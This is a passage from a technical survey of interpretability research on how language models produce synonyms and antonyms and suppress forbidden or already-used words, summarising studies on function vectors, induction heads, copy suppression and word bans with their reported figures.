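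$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}.$$

For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the set $\mathcal{A}$ contained 10 of 448 heads. When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector at layer 9 while GPT-J read a word with no examples, the model gave the correct antonym 48.2 per cent of the time. The vector could even override an instruction to give a synonym, which is the reverse of the Haiku swap. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym of the word in 2.4 per cent of cases without the vector and 52.7 per cent with it. With the vector, it completed the sentence about "injure" with "heal".

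The synonym vector, by contrast, had little effect in GPT-J. When Todd and colleagues passed it directly through the unembedding matrix, the top words were "edible", "adjective", "noun", "slang" and "caster". Three of these look like dictionary labels, and none is a likely synonym of an ordinary word such as "small". The antonym vector's top words, such as "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", at least suggest opposition.

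Even a successful synonym vector couldn't do the whole job directly. Todd and colleagues show why with antonyms. If adding a fixed vector $v$ to the embedding of "small" gave that of "big", and adding it to "big" gave "small", then

$$w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}}, \qquad w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}},$$

and so $2v = 0$. The vector would have to be zero, which would make the two words identical. The same argument applies to any two synonyms that are each other's answers, such as "small" and "little".

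Ignoring the final rescaling, a fixed vector has the same direct effect on the logit of "small" in every prompt. But the model has to lower that logit after `A synonym of "small" is "` and raise it after `A synonym of "little" is "`. A general signal for "synonym" therefore can't exclude the source word by itself. It has to act through a component whose output depends on the word in the prompt, such as an attention head.

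The antonym vector works in this indirect way. When Todd and colleagues added function vectors in the last layers, the vectors had almost no effect, because few components remained to act on them. An artificial vector that matched the antonym vector's effects on only its 100 top words achieved 4.8 per cent accuracy, compared with the original's 48.2 per cent. Matching its effects on the whole vocabulary raised this to 39.6 per cent. But Todd and colleagues used these artificial vectors in the same way as the original, so later components could act on them too.

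### Whether the signal depends on the prompt

A model can represent the same relation differently in different prompt formats, even though Haiku has some language-independent features. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including synonymy and antonymy, from two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. They used three formats: lists of English examples, lists in another language and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended examples and the other from multiple choice.

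They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a *concept vector*. These heads were almost entirely different from those used for the function vectors, and no head ranked in the top five for both kinds of vector in any of the four models.

To compare the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonym examples with translations into French. For the query "salty", the model originally gave the first piece of a French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" only 2 per cent. The table shows which token gained most when they added antonym vectors from each format:

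| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the relation, while the concept vectors made the same answer more likely each time. But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem to strengthen a relation that is already there, whereas function vectors can introduce one.

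Haiku's synonym features don't fit neatly into either group. Like concept vectors, they work across languages, but they also introduced a relation that the prompt hadn't requested. Differences between the models or the methods could explain this. The Haiku experiment changed the language but kept the same kind of sentence, so it doesn't show that the features would work in a word list or a multiple-choice question. If a synonym signal has no effect in a new format, it's worth testing it in the format it came from before concluding that the model has no such signal.

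Extracting a synonym vector is also difficult because a word can have several correct synonyms, while the standard method selects heads by their effect on one expected word. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead ranks heads by how far their output on a task departs from the output expected on ordinary text, which doesn't require specifying a correct answer. The study applied this method to antonyms and five other tasks in GPT-J and Gemma 2 2B, but not to synonyms.

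### Recognising synonyms and antonyms

Diera and Scherp made the broadest comparison of the two relations. They measured their probes' accuracy and also tested which sparse features the probes relied on in Pythia 70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Their WordNet data contained 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations and 1,000 unrelated pairs. Each pair appeared in three neutral sentences, and no word appeared in both the training and the test data.

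For each relation, they selected the features with the largest weights in the probe, 256 of them in Llama. They then made two interventions. One added the features to the representations of unrelated pairs to see whether the probe would now detect the relation. The other removed the features from pairs that had the relation. They measured the change in the *margin*, which is the probe's score for the relation minus its highest score for any of the other three. They also measured how often the probe's answer changed. The results for Llama were as follows, with margins in standardised units:

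| Relation | Change in margin after adding | Increase in pairs given this label | Change in margin after removing | Pairs that lost the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | +2.14 | 66 points | −0.35 | 24% |
| Antonym | +1.88 | 79 points | −0.49 | 62% |
| More general term | +3.07 | 69 points | −0.18 | 35% |
| More specific term | +2.97 | 75 points | −0.94 | 41% |

Antonymy produced the largest changes in the probe's answers and synonymy the smallest. Diera and Scherp conclude that synonymy generally has the weakest causal effect, but the margins don't always fit this pattern. Adding features shifted the margin more for synonyms than for antonyms, and removing them shifted it more for synonyms than for more general terms. Effects in GPT-2 were small for every relation, and those in Pythia were unstable. Random sets of features had less than a tenth of the effect in all three models.

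Some of the difference in the last column comes from the probes' accuracy, because a pair can lose the correct label only if the probe first gave it that label. A rough correction is to divide the losses by the probes' best accuracies for Llama (74 per cent for synonyms and 98 for antonyms). This narrows the gap, but antonyms remain about twice as sensitive, with a loss of about 63 per cent against 32 for synonyms.

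A similar ceiling might explain why synonyms had the larger shift in margin but the smaller increase in labels. If the probe labelled many unrelated pairs as synonyms before the intervention, there were fewer left to change. The published figures don't include those starting rates.

These effects are changes in a probe's classification, not in the next token. Diera and Scherp also averaged the activations over every token in the sentence, so the features may not be active at the position where a model would produce a synonym.

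### Why synonymy looks weaker

The word lists may explain part of the difference. Many antonyms differ by a prefix, such as "hooked" and "unhooked", a pair from the examples that Opiełka and colleagues used. If WordNet's antonyms include many such pairs, a probe could learn to detect the prefix, and keeping the test words out of the training data wouldn't prevent this. Synonyms have no comparable marker. WordNet also groups words by sense, so two words may be synonyms only in a sense that a neutral sentence doesn't suggest.

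Scoring could explain part of the function vector result. Todd and colleagues accepted only one answer per word, which GPT-4 chose when their source listed several. If the synonym vector led GPT-J to answer "tiny" when the list had "little", the answer counted as wrong. A word can have several antonyms too, but common adjectives often have one obvious opposite. Their main tests used only words that the model got right after ten examples. This reduces the problem, but the model may still choose a different synonym without the examples.

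The models themselves may also process synonyms and antonyms differently. To produce an antonym, a model has to reverse part of a word's meaning. To produce a synonym, it can keep that meaning, and Haiku drifted towards synonyms once the "opposite" signal was gone. If synonyms are close to the default, a "synonym" signal doesn't need to promote them much, and its main effect may be to help exclude the source word. The weak synonym vector in GPT-J is consistent with this explanation, but also with the scoring problem.

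Researchers could test the default explanation by removing the synonym features in the original synonym prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should answer "small", while "little" and "tiny" should stay much more likely than unrelated words. If the features also promote the synonyms, the gap between the synonyms and unrelated words should shrink.

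## Checking for promotion of a group followed by removal of the exact word

If synonyms are close to a model's default, the model may not need a component that turns "small" into "little". As in one of the designs described earlier, some components could promote every word that means "small", and others could then remove "small" itself. The promotion would not have to depend on what the prompt contains, or the removal on what the word means.

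The best evidence for such a mechanism comes from factual questions rather than synonyms.

### How models list answers without repeating them

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. A typical answer was "1. Beijing 2. Shanghai 3. Guangzhou". They studied only the lists in which all three answers were correct. Llama produced such lists for 122 of 168 countries, but for only 261 of 2,077 artists and 1,285 of 8,790 actors, perhaps partly because the scoring required exact titles.

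A model could avoid repetition by promoting a different answer each time, for example by changing where its heads attend. Or it could promote all the answers every time and suppress those it has already given. If the model has answered "Beijing" and is about to write its second answer, only the second method would have some components still promoting "Beijing" while others suppress it.

Yan and Jia computed the direct effect of each attention layer and each MLP layer on the first token of every answer. Averaged over both models and all three topics, the effects were as follows:

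- In the middle layers, attention raises the subject of the question, such as "China", and has little effect on the answers.
- From the middle layers onwards, MLPs raise all three answers, including those the model has already given.
- From about layer 28 of 32, attention lowers the answers already given, and MLPs lower them too.
- In the last few layers, both raise the answers again, especially the unused ones.

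So the models keep promoting "Beijing" after writing it. The late effect of attention on a word is positive before the model gives that answer and negative afterwards, which is good evidence that earlier use causes the suppression.

The evidence for promotion is weaker because the study has no control words. MLPs might promote "Beijing" and "Shanghai" because they are cities in China or just because they are cities. Scoring "Paris" and "Madrid" on the same prompts would show which. For synonyms, the corresponding question is whether MLPs promote words that mean "small" or adjectives in general.

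### Tracing the effects back to words in the prompt

To find which words in the prompt caused these effects, Yan and Jia introduced *Token Lens*. It keeps only the part of an attention layer's output that comes from a chosen set of tokens $T$, such as those that make up "Beijing":

$$a_T^{(l)} = \sum_{h} W_O^{(l,h)} \sum_{j \in T} p_j^{(l,h)}\, v_j^{(l,h)}.$$

Here $p_j^{(l,h)}$ is the attention weight from the last token to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, $v_j^{(l,h)}$ is the head's value vector at token $j$, and $W_O^{(l,h)}$ is the matrix that maps the result to the residual stream. Applying direct logit attribution to $a_T^{(l)}$ gives the effect of those tokens on every logit.

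Token Lens doesn't work for MLPs because they have no access to other positions, so Yan and Jia used *attention knockout* instead. They zeroed the attention from the last token to $T$ in every head and layer, then subtracted each MLP layer's resulting effect on the logits from its original effect. Suppose an MLP layer normally changes the logit of "Beijing" by −1, but changes it by +0.5 when the last token can't attend to the earlier "Beijing". The difference is −1.5, so the MLP lowers the word's logit because of information that attention brought from the earlier mention.

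The two methods gave these results for the later layers:

| Tokens that supply the information | Effect through attention | Effect through MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, such as "China" | Lowers "China" | Lowers "China" and raises the answers |
| An earlier answer, such as "Beijing" | Lowers "Beijing" | Lowers "Beijing" and raises the answers not yet given |

The effect of earlier answers resembles the synonym claim, since a word in the prompt leads the model to lower that word and raise related ones. But an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and the ones that lower "Beijing" may not be the ones that raise "Shanghai". Earlier answers also promote related words less strongly than the subject does. Yan and Jia suggest that the model may be reusing computation from its first answer, when it already promoted "Shanghai". If so, the model doesn't need to convert "Beijing" into "Shanghai".

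For the prompt `A synonym of "small" is "`, the effect of the subject is more relevant than the effect of earlier answers, because "small" is what the question is about. The suppression of "China" shows that models can also lower the subject of a question. But "China" is not a city, so it doesn't belong in a list of cities, whereas "small" fits the required meaning perfectly, so suppression would probably have to overcome much stronger promotion.

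Knockout cuts attention in every layer, so it can't show which layer supplied the information that a late MLP used. It can also trigger compensation. When the last token could no longer attend to itself, late MLPs promoted the subject and all the answers more than usual, which looks like self-repair.

Yan and Jia also used *causal tracing*, in which they added noise to the subject or the earlier answers and then restored some of the model's activations to their noise-free values. At its peak, restoring either attention or MLP activations raised the probability of the correct next answer by around 0.55 or more. This shows that the model depends on both the subject and the earlier answers, but not that it suppresses the earlier answers. For example, adding noise to "Beijing" could lower the probability of "Shanghai" either because the model then repeats "Beijing" or because it no longer promotes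 "Shanghai".

These experiments also don't show what triggers the late suppression. Attention might make "Beijing" less likely whenever the word has already appeared, or only when the model is about to repeat it, as in copy suppression. Researchers could weaken the MLPs' promotion of "Beijing" and check whether late attention to the word also falls.

It's also unclear whether the same heads both promote and suppress. The correlation between heads' promotion and suppression rates, described earlier, is weak evidence that they do. Yan and Jia counted a head as promoting if its effect on any of four words was more than one standard deviation above the average for its layer, and as suppressing if any effect was more than one standard deviation below. A head with large outputs will cross both thresholds more often than a head with small ones, whatever its function.

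*Talking Heads* (2024) gives related evidence for the removal step in an older model, GPT-2. It describes *inhibition heads* that attend to earlier items when the model is about to continue a series such as "serotonin, dopamine, and".

### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

Synonyms could also appear without removal of the exact word if the model copies that word only weakly, as described earlier. The strength of the evidence for this depends on how Feucht and colleagues distinguished token induction heads from concept induction heads.

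Concept induction heads were identified using words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. A head that copies one token at a time can predict "w" next, while a head that copies the whole word should already carry information about "ax", the token after that.

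To test a head, they recorded its output at the last random token, just before the second "w". They then inserted this output into a prompt with a different first half, where there was no "waxwing" to copy. The head's *concept copying score* is the average increase in the probability of the word's second token:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big[P(c_2 \mid \text{with the head's output inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{without it})\big].$$

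The set $\mathcal{C}$ contained 1,024 names and other entities. The *token copying score* measured the increase in the probability of the very next token, with random tokens in place of the word.

Few heads scored highly on both measures, and token heads and concept heads attended to different tokens. When a model was about to copy "windowpane", token heads attended to its first token and concept heads to its last, where models tend to store the meaning of a whole word. Individual heads had tiny effects, so the experiments on groups of heads are more convincing. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b scored 0.0011, about ten times the next best.

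In one of these, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish into Italian. They inserted these outputs into a prompt that asked the model to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese, and the model answered with the Chinese word for "child". The heads had carried the meaning of "child" without a particular written form. A signal like this could promote a whole group of synonyms.

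*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applied the same distinction to pronouns and found that removing a small set of concept-copying heads caused large drops in accuracy. Concept heads therefore affect accuracy outside word lists and translation too.

The distinction between concept heads and token heads is less sharp for single-token words, which suit logit measurements. Feucht and colleagues found that ablating concept heads damaged translation less for these words than for longer ones. They suggest that token heads can help with meaning when a word is a single token.

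### What happens without exact copying

After 32 token induction heads were ablated, the models' paraphrases included a few synonyms. Llama-2-7b made small changes to grammar and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Most of the changes involved whole phrases, though, and the results varied by model. Pythia 6.9B lost much of the sentence's meaning, but copied more faithfully when only 16 heads were ablated.

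A simple calculation shows why weak copying might produce synonyms only occasionally. Suppose the concept heads raise "small" by 2 and "little" by 1.5, while the token heads raise "small" by another 3. If these are the only two candidates, "little" has a probability of 3 per cent. Without the token heads, its probability rises to 38 per cent. A model that samples will then often write "little", but "small" remains more likely. For the model to choose "little" reliably, something has to lower "small" or raise "little" further.

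The examples with isolated words fit this calculation. When the researchers gave the ablated models a list of English words to copy, Llama-3-8B copied every word exactly but left out the numbering. Llama-2-7b wrote sentences instead. Its first sentence reused "hospital" from the list, but the second described a woman's "face", where the list had "visage". OLMo-2-7b and Pythia 6.9B reproduced none of the words.

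Feucht and colleagues compare the ablated models to people with deep dyslexia, who understand written words but misread them aloud. In the first documented case, a patient read "canary" as "parrot". These words are related but aren't synonyms, so it's worth checking whether an ablated model also shifts towards related words that aren't synonyms.

Measurements inside the model could show whether a synonym appeared because copying was weak or because something removed the source word:

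| Measurement on the synonym prompt | If a component removes "small" | If exact copying is merely weak |
|---|---|---|
| Most negative direct effect on "small", relative to control words | Clearly below zero | Close to zero |
| Logit of "small" across the layers, relative to control words | Rises, then falls | Rises or levels off |
| Effect of cutting late attention to "small" | "Small" rises | "Small" stays the same or falls |

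Weak copying may depend on the prompt rather than being a fixed property of the model. The word "synonym" in the prompt could reduce the token induction heads' attention to "small", much as the researchers' ablation did. One could test this by comparing the heads' attention in a prompt for a synonym with their attention in a prompt for the same word again.

In the synonym prompts that Feucht and colleagues used, the first list has the source word after "10.", and the model has to give a synonym after "10." in the second list. A token induction head should therefore promote the source word, which is the wrong answer. If this were the main obstacle, ablating these heads should have improved accuracy, but in Llama-2-7b accuracy started low and hardly changed. The model may already have had a way to counter exact copying, or its mistakes may have been words other than the source word. The accuracy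 figures don't distinguish these possibilities.

### Training a model to copy less

Ablation can damage a model in unintended ways, so it's useful to compare models that learned to copy less during training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on ordinary text but left some tokens out of the training loss. For one model, they left out a token if it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the text. For a stricter version, they also left out tokens that completed a similar pair. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66 per cent in one model and 89 per cent in the other. Concept induction heads still developed in the less strict version.

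The researchers then gave each model five examples of a task followed by a new word:

| Tokens left out of training | Accuracy on synonyms | Accuracy on antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Repeated pairs | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Repeated and similar pairs | 3.7% | 7.3% |

Models trained less on copying were more accurate on synonyms, so copying may well interfere with predicting them. But even the best model was wrong more than 96 per cent of the time. Accuracy on antonyms also improved, and by more than on synonyms, which suggests that copying interferes with any task where the answer is a new word.

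The improvement may not come from weak copying alone, because the training meant to weaken copying also strengthened suppression. In the less strict version, Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads whose attention most resembled that of induction heads, and found that six lowered the token they should have copied, compared with only two in the normally trained model. The altered training helps to explain this difference, because it counted only the places where the text did not repeat an earlier pair, and copying the earlier continuation was always wrong there.

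In the behavioural study *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) tested whether synonyms become more likely when a repeated word becomes less likely. The study gave 13 models a word repeated up to 30 times, followed by a new sentence such as "The word I keep thinking about is". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the word's average probability peaked at 12.5 per cent after five repetitions and fell to 6.2 per cent after thirty. The share of attention on the repeated words grew from about 11 per cent after three repetitions to 47 per cent after thirty, as expected if some heads lower the probability of a word they attend to. But Wang did not intervene on attention, so the two trends may be unrelated.

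After thirty repetitions, the word was still 7 to 36 times as likely as all its listed synonyms combined in the four models for which Wang made this comparison, so a repeated word can lose much of its probability without its synonyms becoming the likely answers. The prompt never asked for a different word, so this result doesn't rule out the two-stage mechanism in cases where a synonym is required.

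### Extending the test to synonyms

No one has published a test of the full two-stage account on synonyms. Yan and Jia studied only facts, and Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy on synonyms without reporting what happened to the source word's logit. A direct extension would use a prompt like this:

`List three synonyms of "small": 1. little 2.`

Here "small" is the subject, "little" is an answer already given and "tiny" is an unused answer. The two-stage account predicts that MLPs raise all three above the antonyms and unrelated words. Token Lens should then show late attention lowering "small" and "little", each because it has already appeared. Running the prompt without "little" would let us compare that word before and after the model has used it.

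The knockout needs a change. Cutting attention to "small" in every layer would also prevent its meaning from reaching the last token, so "tiny" would fall whether or not the account is correct. Cutting it only from the layer where suppression begins, which was about layer 28 in Yan and Jia's models, would leave the meaning in place. What happens to "tiny" relative to unrelated words then shows what the late attention had been doing:

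- If "small" rises and "tiny" stays the same, late attention was removing only what is specific to "small".
- If both rise, it was writing something closer to the crude negative of "small", which lowers synonyms too.
- If "small" rises and "tiny" falls, it was suppressing the word and promoting its synonym, so the two stages are not separate.

Whether a model can remove a word so precisely depends on how it separates form from meaning. For word analogies, Feucht and colleagues used two transformations, one for meaning and one for written form, each the sum of 80 heads' OV matrices. (They call the second a "token lens", which is unrelated to Yan and Jia's method.) Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions of these matrices did not reduce accuracy on the analogies. Meaning may therefore take up a small enough part of the residual stream for a late component to remove the form of "small" and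 leave its meaning almost untouched, but this depends on how much the parts for form and meaning overlap.

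## Studying prompts that forbid a word

The prompt `A synonym of "small" is "` rules out "small" only by implication. An instruction such as "do not use the word small" rules it out explicitly, which makes it convenient for studying suppression. Researchers can run the same prompt with a ban on "small", a ban on an unrelated word, or no ban, and compare the scores. Because the ban doesn't name a replacement, they can also see which word the model predicts instead.

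The drawback of forbidding a word in the prompt is that the prompt has to contain it. Naming "small" gives induction heads a word to copy, so the instruction can raise the score of "small" instead of lowering it.

### Forbidden facts in Llama 2

*Forbidden Facts*, the 2023 study that proposed log-odds as a measure of suppression, asked Llama-2-7b-chat to complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The prompt told the model to answer truthfully in one word, but banned a particular word. Banning "California" conflicts with the instruction to answer truthfully because it rules out the correct answer, while banning "Florida" does not. Across 2,634 prompts, banning the correct answer reduced its odds more than 1,000-fold on average, compared with banning a wrong one.

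To find what lowered the answer's probability, the researchers split the final vector at the last token into a sum of 1,057 components: the starting embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. They took one component's output from the run with "California" banned, inserted it into the sum from the run with "Florida" banned, and measured the change in the log-odds of "California", which captures only the component's direct effect.

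They then made the replacements cumulatively, starting with the most important component. Replacing 35 components (28 heads and 7 MLP layers) was enough to reproduce the full suppression. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model needed 36 and 34. These counts come only from bans that worked, because the researchers had kept only facts for which the ban cut the odds at least 100-fold.

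The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 20 per cent of their attention on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for the other heads, and their OV circuits tended to lower whatever token they attended to. L18H9, the most important component, gave the word 57 per cent of its attention, but L31H27, which ranked twelfth, gave it only 0.04 per cent. L19H13 attended to the word more than L31H27 did and had a more suppressive OV circuit, yet it wasn't among the 35. Choosing heads by attention and weights alone would therefore have favoured L19H13 over L31H27.

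The most important heads also attended more to the forbidden word when it was the correct answer, as expected from copy suppression. But the researchers couldn't fully explain any head's attention, and some heads responded to words that the prompt hadn't banned. L27H29, for example, tends to attend to "California" wherever it appears. With an irrelevant ban on "floor", the model gave the correct completion of the Golden Gate sentence a probability of 96.3 per cent. When the researchers described the assistant as "from California" in the instructions, that probability fell to 17.7 per cent and "San Francisco" became the top answer. So when a prompt contains a ban, a head can make a word less likely without responding to the ban.

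### What Llama 2 answers instead

The most direct evidence about synonyms comes from the answers the model gives in place of a banned word in *Forbidden Facts*. Suppose its top four answers are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis" when the prompt bans some other word. If the prompt bans "Football" instead, the model reliably answers "Tennis", even though "Futbol" would be both true and permitted. The paper attributes this to the suppressing heads, which also lower the scores of answers similar to the forbidden one.

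The geometry described earlier shows how this could happen. A 1,000-fold reduction in odds corresponds to lowering the logit by about 6.9. If the heads wrote the crude negative of the forbidden word, the logit of a similar word with a cosine of 0.52 would fall by 3.6, which is a 36-fold reduction in odds. That word could start out 30 times as likely as "Tennis" and still end up less likely.

The study doesn't report how often this pattern occurred, and "Futbol" is closer to another spelling of "Football" than to a true synonym. The result for "soccer" would be more informative. Still, if the heads had promoted words with the same meaning, "Futbol" should have been among the first they promoted.

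### When a ban fails

Models often use a word after being told not to, and these failures can reveal which parts of a model have opposing effects. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, such as "You use scissors to ____ paper", and told it not to use that answer. The prompts covered idioms, facts, common sense and more creative completions. Sampling each prompt 16 times produced 40,000 answers.

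Rana calls the probability of the word without the ban its *semantic pressure*, $P_0$. This sums over capitalised forms and forms with a leading space, so it measures the word and not just one token. A logistic curve relates it to the chance that the model uses the word despite the ban:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)}}.$$

The curve rises from 5 per cent at zero pressure to 45 per cent when the model would otherwise be certain to use the word. The measured rates are less smooth:

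| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana compared failures with successes using the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token. For 624 prompts, this answer included the forbidden word. When the pressure was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 in successes but by only 0.19 in failures.

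Rana points out that part of this gap follows from the definitions. A prompt counts as a failure only if the word still has a high probability under the ban, so weak suppression is almost guaranteed among failures. The same problem affects the finding that bans raised the word's probability in low-pressure failures, because a word that starts below 0.2 usually has to rise to become the model's first choice.

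### Weaker promotion in the last layers

The measurements inside the model are more informative. The logit lens shows successes and failures diverging in layers 22 to 27, the last six of Qwen's 28 layers. In these layers, the MLPs raise the forbidden word's logit in every case, with or without the ban. Under the ban, attention lowers it in the last three layers. The direct effects at layer 27, for prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, are:

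| Component | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | +9.66 | +12.43 |
| Attention | −1.18 | −0.78 |

Together, the two components contribute 3.17 more to the forbidden word in failures than in successes, and the MLP accounts for 2.77 of this difference. Without the ban, the values for the two groups of prompts are nearly identical, so the difference depends on the instruction.

In this layer, successful and failed bans differ mainly in how strongly the MLP promotes the word, and less in how strongly attention suppresses it. A search for components with a negative effect on the word would miss most of this difference. Attention may still indirectly cause the difference in the MLP's effect, because the MLP gets information about the ban through attention.

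This result differs from the one in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, where late MLPs suppressed answers that Llama and Mistral had already given. Both the models and the tasks differ, and a model may exclude a forbidden word in a different way from an answer it has already given. The Qwen figures also lack control words, so it's unclear how much of the MLP's +9.66 is specific to the forbidden word.

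Rana then tested the late layers causally on 250 prompts, half of them failures where enough were available. In a run with the ban, the experiment replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from the run without the ban, after one layer at a time. The forbidden word's probability changed as follows:

| Replacement made after layer | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 17 | Less than 0.01 either way | Less than 0.01 either way |
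| 18 to 19 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
| 20 to 23 | +0.01 to +0.06 | −0.05 to −0.14 |
| 24 to 25 | +0.02 to +0.07 | −0.14 to −0.15 |
| 26 to 27 | +0.24 to +0.38 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

The largest figure, +0.38, comes from the replacement after layer 27. No layers remain after that point, so the replacement restores the prediction the model makes without a ban, and the figure only measures how much the ban had lowered the word in these successes.

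The rows above it show that the word regains at most 0.07 of the 0.38 when the residual stream is replaced after layer 25, even though this removes everything the ban had done at that position so far. Layers 26 and 27 can still attend to the instruction earlier in the prompt, and they evidently use it to recreate most of the suppression. In failures, the replacement lowers the word instead, so the ban had raised it. Nearly all of this effect is present by layer 23 or 24. In this model, naming the word therefore seems to promote it several layers before the ban suppresses it.

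The choice of prompts probably explains why the figures for failures are negative even though the ban lowered the word by 0.19 in high-pressure failures. The patching experiment used equal numbers of prompts from each range of pressure, whereas 438 of the 624 failures in the full set came from the highest range.

The ban raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of the 624 failures, lowered it by more than 0.1 in 40 per cent and had little effect in the rest. It also raised the probability in 13 per cent of successes, a base rate that any explanation of failure has to take into account. These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper. Earlier figures are unreliable because Rana found errors in the January version, including in the measure of pressure and the patching code, and then reran every experiment.

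### Which layers respond to a ban

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found the main effects in much earlier layers of a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They disabled its attention heads and measured how the score of a forbidden word changed. The heads that lowered the word's score most were around layers 8 to 13, and those that raised it most were in layers 12 to 17. Heads from layer 20 onwards generally had smaller effects.

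The two results may be compatible. Disabling a head in layer 10 can change how the model processes the instruction, which changes the information every later layer receives. That head may therefore be necessary for suppression even if a component in layer 27 directly lowers the forbidden word's probability. The replacements in Qwen affected only the last position, where the early layers hold little information about the ban.

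Mann and colleagues classed 30 per cent of attention heads as making the forbidden word less likely, 27 per cent as making it more likely and the rest as neutral. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80 per cent of the tendency to produce the word despite the ban. They also tested nine models on 5,000 prompts with up to 1,024 tokens of other text between the ban and the prediction. The forbidden word was usually most likely soon after the ban, especially when the text in between was on the same topic. They measured only the effect on the forbidden word, so their results don't show whether the heads that made it less likely also made its synonyms more likely.

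### What remains of a forbidden concept

If the meaning of a forbidden word stays active, the model could use it to find a substitute. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* provides some evidence of this.

In that 2024 study, the researchers compared a model's activations on the same requests with and without an added instruction, and used the difference as a steering vector. The vector for "ensure the word does not appear" raised the logit of the word it was supposed to exclude. To exclude a word, they had to subtract the vector for including it.

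Where the researchers read the activations, the ban had mainly added information about which word was forbidden. Later components may need this information to lower the probability of the right word. In the published example, the subtraction changed "by following these steps" to "by following this comprehensive guide". The new phrase fits the sentence, but "guide" isn't a synonym of "steps".

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for forbidden concepts more systematically. They used 17 concepts, such as white bears and knives, and 136 requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment". Each request came in five versions: on its own, with an instruction to include the concept, with a ban on naming it, with a ban on a description of it, and with a ban on something unrelated. The researchers then trained linear probes to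 detect the concept in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

Probe scores were generally highest when the prompt asked for the concept, somewhat lower when it banned the concept, and much lower when it didn't mention the concept. Many of these scores are averages over all tokens, including those that name the concept in the instruction, where the probes would be expected to detect it. The scores at the last token are more relevant to the next word. There, the ban raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.67 at layer 3, but the effect faded in deeper layers. When the ban described the concept without naming it, the averages over all tokens still rose in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models.

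Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how similar the model's answers were to the concept:

| Version of the request | Average similarity to the concept | Answers that named it |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Ban on something unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% |
| Ban on the concept | 0.284 | 0% |
| Instruction to include the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% |

In matched comparisons, answers written under a ban on mentioning a concept were 0.012 more similar to that concept than answers with no added instruction. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as a drift towards related ideas. For example, a ban on mentioning self-harm often led to answers about crisis management and safety planning. But the drift disappears when the comparison is with answers written under an unrelated ban, which is the better control because it also contains a prohibition. Answers under the relevant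 ban were 0.0115 less similar to the concept than those answers.

Neither comparison is entirely fair. The researchers excluded answers that broke the ban, which may be why the table shows none, but in the other conditions they kept answers that named the concept. Those answers probably raised the averages for both controls. Comparing only answers that avoid the word would show whether any drift remains. Even then, a similarity score for a whole answer couldn't distinguish synonyms from words on the same topic.

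Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports the same ordering in Claude, measured with the Jacobian lens. When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept, it appeared less than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more than when they never mentioned it. However, an active concept doesn't necessarily affect the next word. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence, its representation of the word returned to baseline by the final layer. In the older Claude 3 models, it stayed above baseline. Finding the meaning of "small" in the middle layers is therefore not evidence that anything promotes "little" at the output.

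### Three ways to forbid a word in Taboo

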